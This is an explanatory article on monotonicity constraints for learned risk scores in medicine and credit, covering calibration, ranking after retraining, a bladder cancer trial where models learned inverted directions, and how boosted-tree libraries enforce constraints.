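# Monotonicity constraints on learned risk scores and whether they survive retraining

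## What does it mean for a risk score to be monotone or to preserve a ranking?

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a case, with a higher number meaning that a bad outcome is more likely. For triage, a hospital emergency department can compute a score from a patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and staff see the patients with the highest scores first. Lenders score loan applicants by their probability of default and turn away those above a cut-off, or charge them more. Mail filters and malware scanners score each message or file and move anything over a threshold to a junk folder or into quarantine. These uses all rank cases by score or apply a cut-off to decide how to handle them.

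Many of these scores come from models fitted to reproduce past outcomes as closely as possible, which does not guarantee that they behave as a doctor or a loan officer would expect. A monotonicity constraint addresses part of this problem by requiring that making a case worse on a chosen feature never lowers its score. A ranking constraint requires a new version of the model to keep cases in the same order as the old one. Organisations refit their scores as new data come in, as the population changes, and sometimes as the score itself changes whom they treat or lend to. Whether either constraint still holds after refitting depends on what exactly it applies to.

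### Monotone in one feature, and in several

Write $f(x)$ for the score of a case $x$, where $x$ is the list of the case's features and $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The score is monotone in feature $j$ if, for all $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in feature $j$,

$$x_j \le x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

If a higher value means lower risk, as with oxygen saturation, the second inequality flips. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) give the example that the probability of default should increase with the number of past-due payments. They note that one can check this condition for a smooth score by confirming that the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to the feature is never negative.

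The inequality between the scores is weak, so a score may stay flat as a feature worsens, and a model that gives every case the same score is monotone in every feature. The condition also applies to every combination of feature values, including ones that no real patient or borrower has had.

Someone has to decide which features to constrain and in which direction. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a benchmark on five public credit data sets, Koklev (2025) required predicted default risk to rise with the ratio of debt to income and to fall with the FICO score, a widely used American credit rating. He chose directions from economic reasoning, earlier credit research and evidence in the training data alone, checked that each feature's numerical coding ran in the same direction as its meaning, and left a feature unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. In *Fixing a Model That Learned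 Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of bladder cancer recurrence with 18 predictors and used published clinical risk systems to fix a direction for seven of them: tumour grade, stage, number and diameter, recurrence rate, age, and the presence of carcinoma in situ (a flat high-grade tumour). Some features, such as body temperature in triage, should have no fixed direction, because fever and hypothermia are both dangerous.

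With several directed features, the definition must specify when one case is worse than another overall. A case $x'$ is at least as bad as $x$ if it is at least as bad on every directed feature and equal on all the others. Two cases form a comparable pair if either one is at least as bad as the other. A violation is a comparable pair in which the worse case gets the lower score. The relation is a partial order, so some pairs are not comparable. For example, a patient with a larger tumour and a patient with more tumours are incomparable because each is worse on one feature.

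A score that is monotone in each directed feature separately has no violations under this partial order, because we can get from the better case to the worse one by changing one feature at a time, and no step can lower the score. With two features, the steps are from $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x'_1, x_2)$ and then to $(x'_1, x'_2)$. The middle case may never have occurred in the data, which is one reason the definition has to cover all combinations.

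The condition of equality on the other features is easy to overlook, and formal definitions differ on it. In their survey of the field, Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, write the relation over the directed features only. That is harmless when every feature has a direction. Otherwise, two patients who tie on all the directed features would each count as at least as bad as the other, so they would need equal scores, and the undirected features could have no effect on anything. (Chen and Ye also study pairwise monotonicity, a further condition under which one feature must weigh more than another, as a recent missed payment should weigh more than an old one.)

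### Direction, observed risk and order

Monotonicity in a feature is a fact about the function $f$ alone. One can settle it without knowing how a single case turned out.

People also call a score monotone when cases with higher scores have the bad outcome more often, which is a different property. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "risk monotonicity". It describes AgentScore, a system in which language-model agents assemble clinical checklists, and reports that observed risk rose with the score in every data set, with one small exception. In the MIMIC Lung data, patients with a score of zero had the outcome slightly more often than patients with a score of one. This is probably noise, because only 13 patients had a score of zero, against several thousand at each other value. Still, it shows that risk monotonicity depends on both the score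 and the population, and that we can only estimate it.

Either property can hold without the other. In the trial that Abbas and colleagues analysed, patients with more advanced tumours had fewer recurrences, plausibly because doctors treated them more aggressively. A score based only on tumour stage, with more points for higher stages, would be monotone in stage, but observed risk would fall as the score rose. Conversely, a model can rank patients well overall even if one feature has the wrong sign, as long as the other features carry enough information.

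Two versions of a model agree in order if they rank a given set of cases the same way. This doesn't depend on actual outcomes or on the direction in which each feature moves the score, so two versions can agree perfectly and both be badly wrong. Two versions can also both be monotone and still disagree. Suppose applicant A spends 45% of her income on debt and has never missed a payment, while applicant B spends 20% and has missed two. The old score adds ten points per missed payment to the debt percentage, which gives A 45 and B 40. After a refit, each missed payment adds fifteen points, so A still scores 45 but B scores 50. Both versions are monotone in both features, but they rank the two applicants in opposite orders.

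### How little of the ranking monotonicity fixes

A and B could change places because they are incomparable, and most pairs are like them once there are more than a few features. Take two cases at random, and suppose that all $d$ features have a direction, that they are independent of each other, and that they are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. On each feature the chance that the first case is the worse one is ½. The chance that it is worse on all of them is therefore $2^{-d}$, and the second case has the same chance, so the pair is comparable with probability

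$$2 \cdot 2^{-d} = 2^{1-d}.$$

With two independent continuous features, the expected share of comparable pairs is 50%. With three it is 25%, and with seven it is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The shapes of the distributions make no difference because, as Ilienko and Jin (2026) point out in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, replacing each value by its quantile makes the features uniform. The 435 patients that Abbas and colleagues analysed form 94,395 pairs, of which about 1,475 would be comparable with seven such features. With 18, the expected number is below one.

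Real features are rarely independent, and this matters a great deal. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive the same formula for competing objectives in optimisation and add that positive correlation raises the probability while negative correlation lowers it. Coarse scales raise it too, because ties count as "at least as bad". The size of the effect is visible in *Fuzzy k-Nearest Neighbors with monotonicity constraints* (2020), which lists the share of comparable pairs in twelve data sets common in this literature. Five of them, with the formula's value alongside:

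| Data set | Directed features | $2^{1-d}$ | Actual share of comparable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| artiset (artificial) | 2 | 50% | 49.79% |
| ESL | 4 | 12.5% | 70.65% |
| Wisconsin | 9 | 0.39% | 58.04% |
| SWD | 10 | 0.20% | 12.62% |
| Boston housing | 13 | 0.024% | 14.85% |

The artificial set fits the formula almost exactly, but the real ones are far from it, and the average across all twelve sets is about a third. The 1.6% is therefore calculated for an idealised case and should not be treated as a measurement of any particular score. Undirected features, which these data sets lack, have an effect in the opposite direction. A pair of patients in the bladder cancer model would also have to match on eleven undirected predictors, and two randomly chosen cases will practically never match on even one undirected feature if it is continuous.

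A monotonicity constraint does not determine the order of any incomparable pair. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) restates the standard result from order theory that every partial order extends to a total order, meaning a complete ranking that respects all the existing comparisons. There are usually many such rankings, and each can be produced by a monotone score. For any incomparable pair A and B, at least one ranking puts A first and at least one puts B first. So even if a third of the pairs in a data set are comparable, a refit could reverse any given pair among the other two thirds without violating the constraint.

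### AUROC, calibration and isotonic regression

The usual measure of how well a score orders cases is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random case with the bad outcome scores higher than a random case without it. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of prediction in surgical patients, also calls it the c-statistic. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two borrowers default, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three repay, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score ranks the defaulter higher in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

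AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five would not change it. It is also an average, so a different model could reach 5/6 by misplacing the other defaulter. Equal AUROCs therefore do not show that two versions order cases alike. Rank-based compatibility was designed to measure this. It is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly.

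A risk score is well calibrated if its numbers are right as probabilities. By the test in *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots in the veins, *x* of 100 people with a predicted risk of *x*% should have the event. A score can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. In an example from *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model*, the model predicts 7% for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk one, when the true risks are 70% and 10%. These errors do little harm if staff only use the score to sort a queue, but a lot if they treat everyone above 5%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

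The article *Calibration* separates four levels of increasing strictness:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too timid on average. The calibration slope measures this, with a target of 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.
- Moderate calibration: the *x*-in-100 condition holds at every level of predicted risk.
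- Strong calibration: the same condition holds for every combination of features.

Moderate calibration implies that observed risk rises with the score. Monotonicity in the features implies none of the four levels of calibration. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) makes this point for credit scoring, where guaranteeing the direction of feature effects does not guarantee calibration or determine error rates across subpopulations. Strong calibration can also conflict with a monotonicity constraint. A strongly calibrated score equals the true risk in its population, so if that risk falls as tumour stage rises, with the model's other features held fixed, the score must fall too, even if the constraint requires it to rise with stage.

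Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function to data and is commonly used to turn a raw score into a calibrated probability. Given observed values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in order of the score, it finds the fitted values $\hat{y}_1 \le \dots \le \hat{y}_n$ with the smallest sum of squared errors. The standard algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, finds a value larger than its right-hand neighbour, replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values are non-decreasing.

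Say a lender divides past borrowers into four equal groups by score and finds default rates of 10, 40, 20 and 24%, from the lowest scores to the highest. The 40 and the 20 are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 30. Both 30s exceed the 24 that follows, so the algorithm pools all three groups at their average of 28, which gives 10, 28, 28 and 28%. Stopping after the first pooling and raising the last group to 30 would also give a non-decreasing sequence, but with a squared error of 236 instead of 224. The lender can no longer tell the top three groups apart. Isotonic regression can create such ties, but it never reverses the order of two scores.

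### Kinds of retraining

Retraining means fitting the model's parameters again on new data. Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and repeats the whole fitting procedure on a new data set, which may include some or all of the old data. Continued training starts from the old parameters, for example by further updating a neural network's weights or adding trees to a model made of many decision trees. Continued training will probably keep the new version closer to the old one than retraining from scratch would, at least when there are few new data, but this is not guaranteed.

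Recalibration leaves $f$ unchanged and passes its output through a function $g$ of the score alone, so the new score is $g(f(x))$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, every pair of cases keeps its order, so the AUROC stays the same and every violation remains. Abbas and colleagues recalibrated their unconstrained model with Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the score. The calibration slope moved from 1.13 to 1.00, the AUROC stayed at 0.718, and the features that had pushed risk in the wrong direction still did so. Using isotonic regression for $g$ might turn some violations into ties, but the score would then no longer distinguish between the two cases.

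### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data the model is later applied to. The probability of seeing a case $x$ with outcome $y$ is $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and either factor can change. In an input shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will see younger applicants with shorter credit histories, but an applicant with given features is as likely to default as before. When $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the same features imply a different risk. A recession can change the risk of default at a given debt ratio, and a hospital can change the risk for patients with given features by changing its treatment policy. Abbas and colleagues expect a learned association between tumour stage and low risk to fail in a clinic that assigns treatment differently.

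A shift in the inputs affects calibration differently from a change in the relation between features and outcome. A strongly calibrated score stays calibrated under any shift in the inputs, because it is correct for each combination of features and the shift changes only how often each combination occurs. A moderately calibrated score may not stay calibrated, because it can be too high for one kind of applicant and too low for another at the same predicted risk, and these errors cancel only while the mix of applicants stays the same. If the relation changes, even a strongly calibrated score becomes miscalibrated.

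The two kinds of shift often occur together, and a test on later data is not enough to distinguish them. Koklev split only one of his five data sets by time, the one from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. He used loans from 2007 to 2015 for fitting and loans from 2017 and 2018 for testing, and left out 2016. He split the other four at random, so their test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and the results on them provide no information about either kind of shift.

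## Do learned scores get directions wrong, and would ordinary validation notice?

Learned scores do get directions wrong, and one of the best-documented cases comes from a clinical trial with careful follow-up. The BOXIT trial enrolled 472 patients at 51 British centres between 2007 and 2012 to test whether the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib delays the return of bladder cancer that has not reached the muscle of the bladder wall. *BOXIT* (Kelly, Tan and colleagues, 2019) found no clear benefit. In a preprint of October 2026, Abbas and colleagues used the trial's records to predict recurrence. They left out 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up, since nobody could reliably label them recurrence-free. Among the remaining 435 patients, 153 (35.2%) had a recurrence.

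The main model was XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees. It had 18 predictors, seven of them directed. Abbas and colleagues fitted it once with monotonicity constraints on those seven (the next section explains how this works for trees) and once without, changing nothing else. They also fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. They split the patients into five parts and tested each model on each part after fitting it on the other four. They repeated this with ten different splits, which gave 50 fits per model.

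### The counterfactual direction test

To find out which way each feature moved the score, Abbas and colleagues ran the following test on every fit:

1. Take a patient from the data used for the fit and record the predicted risk.
2. Change one directed feature to the next-worse value that occurs in the cohort, for example tumour stage from Ta (within the bladder lining) to T1 (into the layer beneath). Leave the other 17 predictors alone.
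3. Compute the risk again. If it has fallen, count a violation and note the size of the fall.
4. Repeat for every patient and every directed feature, then average the share of violations over the 50 fits.

Each comparison pairs a real patient with a hypothetical one who is worse on exactly one feature, so the two form a comparable pair. The first two columns of numbers below give the results without constraints. The last two concern SHAP, discussed shortly.

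| Feature | Risk fell, % of tests | Largest fall, percentage points | SHAP correlation, unconstrained | SHAP correlation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2 | 20.2 | −0.66 | +0.67 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3 | 21.8 | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3 | 17.5 | −0.78 | +0.91 |
| Age | 40.0 | 20.4 | +0.34 | +0.91 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6 | 6.6 | +0.87 | +0.92 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7 | 11.9 | +0.84 | +0.87 |
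| Recurrence rate | 7.6 | 10.8 | +0.78 | +0.79 |

On average over the seven features, the unconstrained model reversed 47.5% of the tests. The constrained model reversed none, which its fitting procedure guarantees.

These percentages include falls of any size, so a feature with almost no effect can still have a high percentage. Some of the hypothetical patients are also impossible. The stages in this cohort are ordered Ta, T1, Tis, and Tis means carcinoma in situ, so a T1 patient can't be moved to Tis while a separate predictor still records no carcinoma in situ. The definition of monotonicity covers such combinations, but a violation there seems less worrying than one between two patients who could both exist.

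Choosing a simpler model would not have solved the problem. Logistic regression was hardly better, averaging 41.1%. Its weight for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 fits, its weight for grade in 47 and its weight for stage in 41. A negative weight reverses the feature's effect for every patient. A random forest, another method that combines decision trees, had about the same rate of reversals as XGBoost.

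### Why AUROC and calibration gave no warning

The AUROC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). The unconstrained model did have a calibration fault, as it predicted more recurrences than occurred (observed-to-expected ratio 0.80). But this fault is common, and the recalibration described earlier removed it without changing any direction.

Neither measure could have helped much, because the reversal was present in the data. Recurrence fell from 45.1% of patients at stage Ta to 28.4% at T1 and 18.8% at Tis. The held-out patients came from the same trial and had the same pattern. Assigning T1 patients a lower risk than Ta patients therefore improves a model's ranking of the held-out patients, and its probabilities can be accurate too. Discovering the problem requires either data with a different pattern or a check of the directions.

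AUROC was also insensitive to how the model used stage because the model could perform adequately without it. Abbas and colleagues refitted the constrained model with progressively fewer predictors, and its AUROC was still 0.727 with only five.

### What SHAP shows and hides

SHAP is a popular method for explaining individual predictions. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

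Suppose the average prediction is 35%. For one patient, the prediction is 30% given only their stage, 45% given only their number of tumours, and 38% given both. Stage lowers the prediction by 5 points if we add it first and by 7 points if we add it second, so its SHAP value is the average, −6. The number of tumours raises the prediction by 10 points if we add it first and by 8 points if we add it second, so its SHAP value is +9. The two values sum to +3, the difference in points between 35% and 38%. With more features, we average over every possible order of adding them.

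People usually summarise a whole model by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over all patients and plotting the largest averages as a bar chart. This discards the sign, so a feature that moves risk by six points in the wrong direction gets the same bar as one that moves it by six points in the right direction. Stage and carcinoma in situ also had such small values that neither ranked among the top ten predictors in either version of the model, so the usual plots would not have shown them.

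The signed SHAP values did show the inversion, so the preprint abstract's claim that SHAP was blind to it is true only of these magnitudes. In the table above, the correlation between a patient's stage and the SHAP value for stage is −0.85 without constraints and +0.88 with them. An analyst who had plotted the signed values for all seven directed features would have seen three pointing the wrong way.

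Signed SHAP values are still a poor substitute for the direction test. They flagged the number of tumours in 8.4% of cases, while the test found reversals in 19.7%. They also falsely flagged age in 10.8% of cases in the constrained model, which has no violations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the method more broadly and advises against using it except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

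Asking clinicians to review explanations one patient at a time may not be enough either. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) fitted constrained and unconstrained models of survival after prostate cancer treatment. They showed six clinicians pairs of SHAP charts for 216 patients and asked which chart showed the better prediction. The clinicians saw the difference between the models more clearly when the two explanations were further apart, so they would probably miss small reversals.

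### Asthma and the treatment paradox

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a wrong direction. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the score to decide on admissions might have sent asthmatics home.

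The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected for it, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting, so they used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the pattern too, but they could simply change its asthma weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to 14,199 of these patients. It again treated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s saw those patterns.

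In the treatment paradox, a risk factor looks protective in the data because people who have it are treated more intensively. The treatment can also weaken a predictor without reversing its direction. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* gives the example of a short cervix, which predicts premature birth but also leads doctors to prescribe progesterone, which lowers that risk.

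Abbas and colleagues think the same thing probably happened in BOXIT, and the trial's design fits this. Kelly and colleagues report that the protocol assigned high-risk patients a course of BCG, a bacterial preparation put into the bladder to provoke an immune response, then maintenance doses for three years. For intermediate-risk patients, it recommended only six weekly doses of the chemotherapy drug mitomycin. Everyone with a T1 tumour had a second operation to check that the tumour had not reached the muscle. After three years, 75% of high-risk patients on celecoxib and 68% on placebo were free of recurrence, compared with 52% and 50% of intermediate-risk patients.

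But this doesn't prove that treatment caused the reversal. Many high-risk patients did not get the full treatment: 61% received maintenance BCG at month 4 and only 13% at month 36. Abbas and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial's data contain no measure of treatment intensity sufficiently independent of severity, so they could not test the explanation directly.

The trial's entry criteria may also have contributed to the reversal. BOXIT took only intermediate- and high-risk patients, so someone with an early-stage tumour generally needed another risk factor to enter. Cox, Saramago and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs*, report that 51.2% of the intermediate-risk patients had had bladder cancer before, compared with 27.8% of the high-risk patients. Earlier tumours predict later ones, which would make the early-stage group look worse. Abbas and colleagues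 say they have ruled out selection bias because the reversal also appears among all 472 enrolled patients, but this only rules out their own exclusion of 37 patients as the cause. Their models do include the rate of earlier recurrences, which should account for some of the difference, but perhaps not all.

Another possibility is that the clinical expectation is partly out of date because stage has little to do with recurrence in patients on modern treatment. Abbas and colleagues cite an analysis of patients on maintenance BCG in which the number of tumours and the earlier recurrence rate predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death.

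### Telling a learned pattern from noise

Confounding by treatment cannot explain every reversal in the table. In BOXIT, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as clinicians are taught to expect, but the unconstrained model lowered its prediction in 19.7% of the tests that added tumours, once by 11.9 points. Abbas and colleagues point out that the model was therefore not faithfully reproducing a pattern in an unusual cohort.

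Noise seems the most likely cause. According to a standard sample-size calculation in the preprint, a model with 18 predictors needs 1,454 patients, more than three times the number available. Boosted trees can fit a dip in risk to a handful of patients, even if the feature's overall effect is in the right direction. The signed SHAP values for the number of tumours fit this explanation, since they rise strongly with the feature (correlation +0.84).

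The logistic regression is a further check because it adjusts for the other features but gives each one a single direction, so it cannot produce local dips. Its violation rates were 100% for carcinoma in situ, 94% for grade and 82% for stage. The average over all seven features was 41.1%, or about 288 percentage points in total, which leaves about 12 points for number of tumours, recurrence rate, age and diameter combined. That corresponds to around six negative weights out of 200. The trees' violations on these four features therefore look like noise, while those on carcinoma in situ, grade and stage look like they reflect a real association in this cohort.

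The 50 fits overlap heavily, since two fits from the same split share three quarters of their training patients. A reversal that appears in all of them is a stable feature of these 435 people, but it might not appear in another trial. The reversal for stage has some outside support, since T1 patients also had fewer recurrences than Ta patients in PHOTO, another British trial.

More data should reduce noise but leave confounding in place. In the prostate cancer study, Vallon and colleagues trained constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved AUROC only with samples of 100 or 200. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the samples grew, but levelled off above zero. They suggest that chance explains much of the gap in small samples and that the remainder is a true difference between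 the models.

They also trained one pair of models, constrained and unconstrained, on all 68,345 available patients. Both had an AUROC of 0.77, but in the unconstrained model, average predicted survival did not fall steadily with stage, prostate-specific antigen level, or secondary Gleason pattern (a measure of how abnormal the cancer cells look). Some of the reversals were in ranges with plenty of patients, but they are not necessarily all real patterns. A neural network trained on the same data produced a quite different curve for stage, so at least some of the shape must depend on the choice of model.

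### When should a constraint override the data?

If a score gets a direction wrong because of noise, and the right direction is well established, the constraint is easy to justify. In both cancer studies, the constraint did not measurably reduce AUROC.

It's harder to say whether a learned direction is wrong when the data contain a real association that contradicts clinical knowledge. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) argues that the original pneumonia model, including its asthma pattern, is correct for an insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally receive, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without that care.

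Most models estimate risk only under the treatment pattern in their own data. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that this happens when a model ignores treatment after the time of prediction. If doctors change that pattern in response to the score, the next model learns from different data, which a later section covers. For decisions about treatment, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call for "prediction under interventions", which estimates risk under each treatment option and requires causal methods and suitable data.

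A monotonicity constraint does not replace this. It fixes the sign of an effect but gives no information about its size, and Abbas and colleagues say explicitly that their constraint is not a causal claim. In their study, it mostly removed the influence of the three features with the wrong direction instead of correcting that direction. In the constrained model, the median importance rank was 15th of 18 for grade, 17th for stage and 18th for carcinoma in situ.

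If the observed rates fall throughout, the best non-decreasing fit is flat, as isotonic regression on stage alone shows. Recurrence rates fall from 45.1% to 28.4% to 18.8% as stage rises, so the fit assigns all three groups the cohort average of 35.2%.

Abbas and colleagues argue that a model with no stage effect is safer because they expect the inverted association to fail in other clinics. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. When they held out groups of sites in turn, both versions reached an AUROC of 0.721, but all those sites followed the same trial protocol. The study used data from only one trial and had no external validation.

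Removing a feature's effect can also leave a score unsuitable for the decision it supports. Asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk without hospital care, so a score that ignores asthma still ranks them too low for admission. Caruana and colleagues would let an expert either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. An expert who redraws it has to choose the size of the effect by judgement, because collecting the correct data would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML*.

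The constraint also does not restrict the undirected features. Abbas and colleagues report that their model made up for the three silenced features with the eleven undirected ones. They had removed composite variables that encode stage or carcinoma in situ, but any other predictor correlated with severity could bring back some of the old pattern. A patient with more advanced disease might then still get a lower score than one with milder disease. This would not violate the constraint, because the two patients would also differ on undirected features.

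Another approach is to include treatment among the predictors, as *Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)* did with blood-pressure drugs and magnesium sulfate. This should help if the data record treatment differences well. The BOXIT models kept a predictor for any induction treatment and still learned the reversal, perhaps because it contains little information about treatment intensity.

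### Features to leave undirected

Some features have no single direction to enforce. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk was low for body temperatures between 36 and 40°C, somewhat higher between 32 and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. A modeler can leave such a feature unconstrained or replace it with two constrained ones, which for temperature would be degrees below the normal range and degrees above it.

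Missing values can create a similar problem. In the same data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant that it was normal or had not been measured. A constraint that the score never falls as heart rate rises would treat these patients as having the slowest hearts. They could never score higher than a patient with a dangerously slow pulse of 20, but that patient could never score higher than one with a pulse of 130.

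The right direction can also depend on another feature or on the population. Pneumonia risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. But the pneumonia model also predicted a drop in risk above age 100, where there were hardly any patients. In his slides, Caruana uses monotonicity to remove that drop, which seems reasonable.

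An odd result may be a discovery if experts disagree about the direction or nobody has studied it. *Other design considerations*, a guide for a project on birth outcomes, distinguishes *incorrect* findings, which contradict a well-established direction, from merely *unexpected* ones. Vallon and colleagues followed a similar principle. They surveyed five clinicians, looked for features whose direction a majority agreed on, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and constrained nine of 23 features.

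Choosing the directions carefully matters because the direction test cannot catch mistakes in them. Abbas and colleagues took their directions from published risk systems and used the same list for the constraints and the test, so a constrained model would pass even if the list were wrong. The risk tables in common use are based on patients treated before maintenance BCG, and Abbas and colleagues note that these tables overestimate recurrence in patients who receive BCG. The case for assigning a direction to stage is strong for progression or death, but stage may belong among the disputed features for recurrence under current treatment.

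## How is monotonicity enforced in boosted trees, and what does it cost?

A gradient-boosted model is a sum of small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether a borrower has ever missed a payment, until each case reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A case's raw score $s$ is the sum of its leaf values across all the trees. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the raw score into a probability.

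The program builds the trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. If $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$ (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and $p_i$ is its current predicted probability, the standard value of a leaf is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \lambda},$$

where the sums run over the cases in the leaf and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a setting that shrinks the values towards zero. The program chooses its questions greedily. It tries many thresholds on every feature and keeps the split that reduces the loss most, without looking ahead to the splits that will follow.

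### Rejecting splits and passing down bounds

Suppose a lender has records of 400 borrowers, each with a current prediction of 0.5, and sets $\lambda$ to 0. The candidate for the first split is whether the borrower has missed a payment. Of the 200 who have not, 80 defaulted, so their leaf value is $(80-100)/50 = -0.4$. Of the 200 who have, 130 defaulted, so theirs is $(130-100)/50 = 0.6$. The lender requires that missed payments never lower the score, and −0.4 is below 0.6, so the program accepts the split. If the value for borrowers with missed payments had been the lower one, the program would have rejected the split and chosen the best remaining one.

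Checking each split alone is not enough. Say the program next divides both groups by whether the borrower is self-employed, which is an undirected feature:

| Missed a payment? | Self-employed? | Borrowers | Defaults | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 120 | 34 | −0.87 |
| No | Yes | 80 | 46 | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 120 | 86 | 0.87 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 44 | 0.20 |

Every split here passes the check, because the split on missed payments goes in the required direction and the other two are on a feature with no monotonicity constraint. But a self-employed borrower's value now falls from 0.30 to 0.20 if she misses a payment.

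To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the two values at the first split, $(-0.4+0.6)/2 = 0.1$, as a bound for every leaf below it. No leaf on the left may exceed 0.1, and no leaf on the right may fall below it. The program therefore removes the violation by clipping the 0.30 to 0.1 and leaving the 0.20 unchanged. Any further split on a directed feature inside either branch adds its own midpoint and narrows the bounds below it.

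This works for trees of any depth. Two borrowers who differ only in their number of missed payments follow the same path through a tree until a split on missed payments separates them, if any does. The borrower with fewer missed payments then goes left, where every leaf value is at or below the midpoint, and the other goes right, where every leaf value is at or above it. So the borrower with more missed payments cannot get the lower value.

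A sum of such trees is also monotone. If $x'$ is worse than $x$ on one directed feature and equal on the rest, then $f_t(x') - f_t(x) \ge 0$ for every tree $t$, and a sum of non-negative differences is non-negative. Programs usually multiply each tree by a learning rate, which preserves monotonicity because the rate is positive. The logistic function is increasing, so the probability is monotone as well. This proof does not depend on the data, which is why the constrained bladder cancer model had no violations even for patients who could not exist.

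The procedure is stricter than it needs to be. One tree could fall by 0.1 where another rises by 0.3, and the total would still rise, but the program allows no tree to fall. A later section covers the harder problem of proving that an ensemble is monotone when some of its trees are not. The midpoint rule also fixes a bound before the program looks at the self-employed separately. The best monotone fit for them would pool the two groups, as isotonic regression does, and give both a value of 0.25, based on 90 defaults among 160 borrowers. The midpoint rule gives them 0.10 and 0.20. Later trees can make up some of the difference because the bounds apply to each tree's leaves, not to the total.

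### XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost

The three most widely used boosting libraries let the user mark each feature as increasing (1), decreasing (−1) or unconstrained (0). XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* demonstrates the setting on simulated data in which the outcome rises with one feature and falls with another, with a wave added to each trend. The unconstrained model reproduces the waves, while the constrained one keeps only the trends. The waves are part of the true relationship in this simulation, so the constraint makes the model less accurate, but it would help if the waves were noise.

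The same page warns that constrained trees may be shallower than necessary. To save time, XGBoost's histogram methods group a feature's values into bins and try thresholds only between bins. If every remaining candidate split would violate the constraint, the branch stops growing, so the page suggests using more bins. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost also handles constraints on trees whose leaves hold several numbers, one per outcome. If two child leaves are in the wrong order for one outcome, XGBoost gives both the value that fits their pooled cases, clipped to the inherited bounds. Isotonic regression likewise averages neighbouring values that are out of order.

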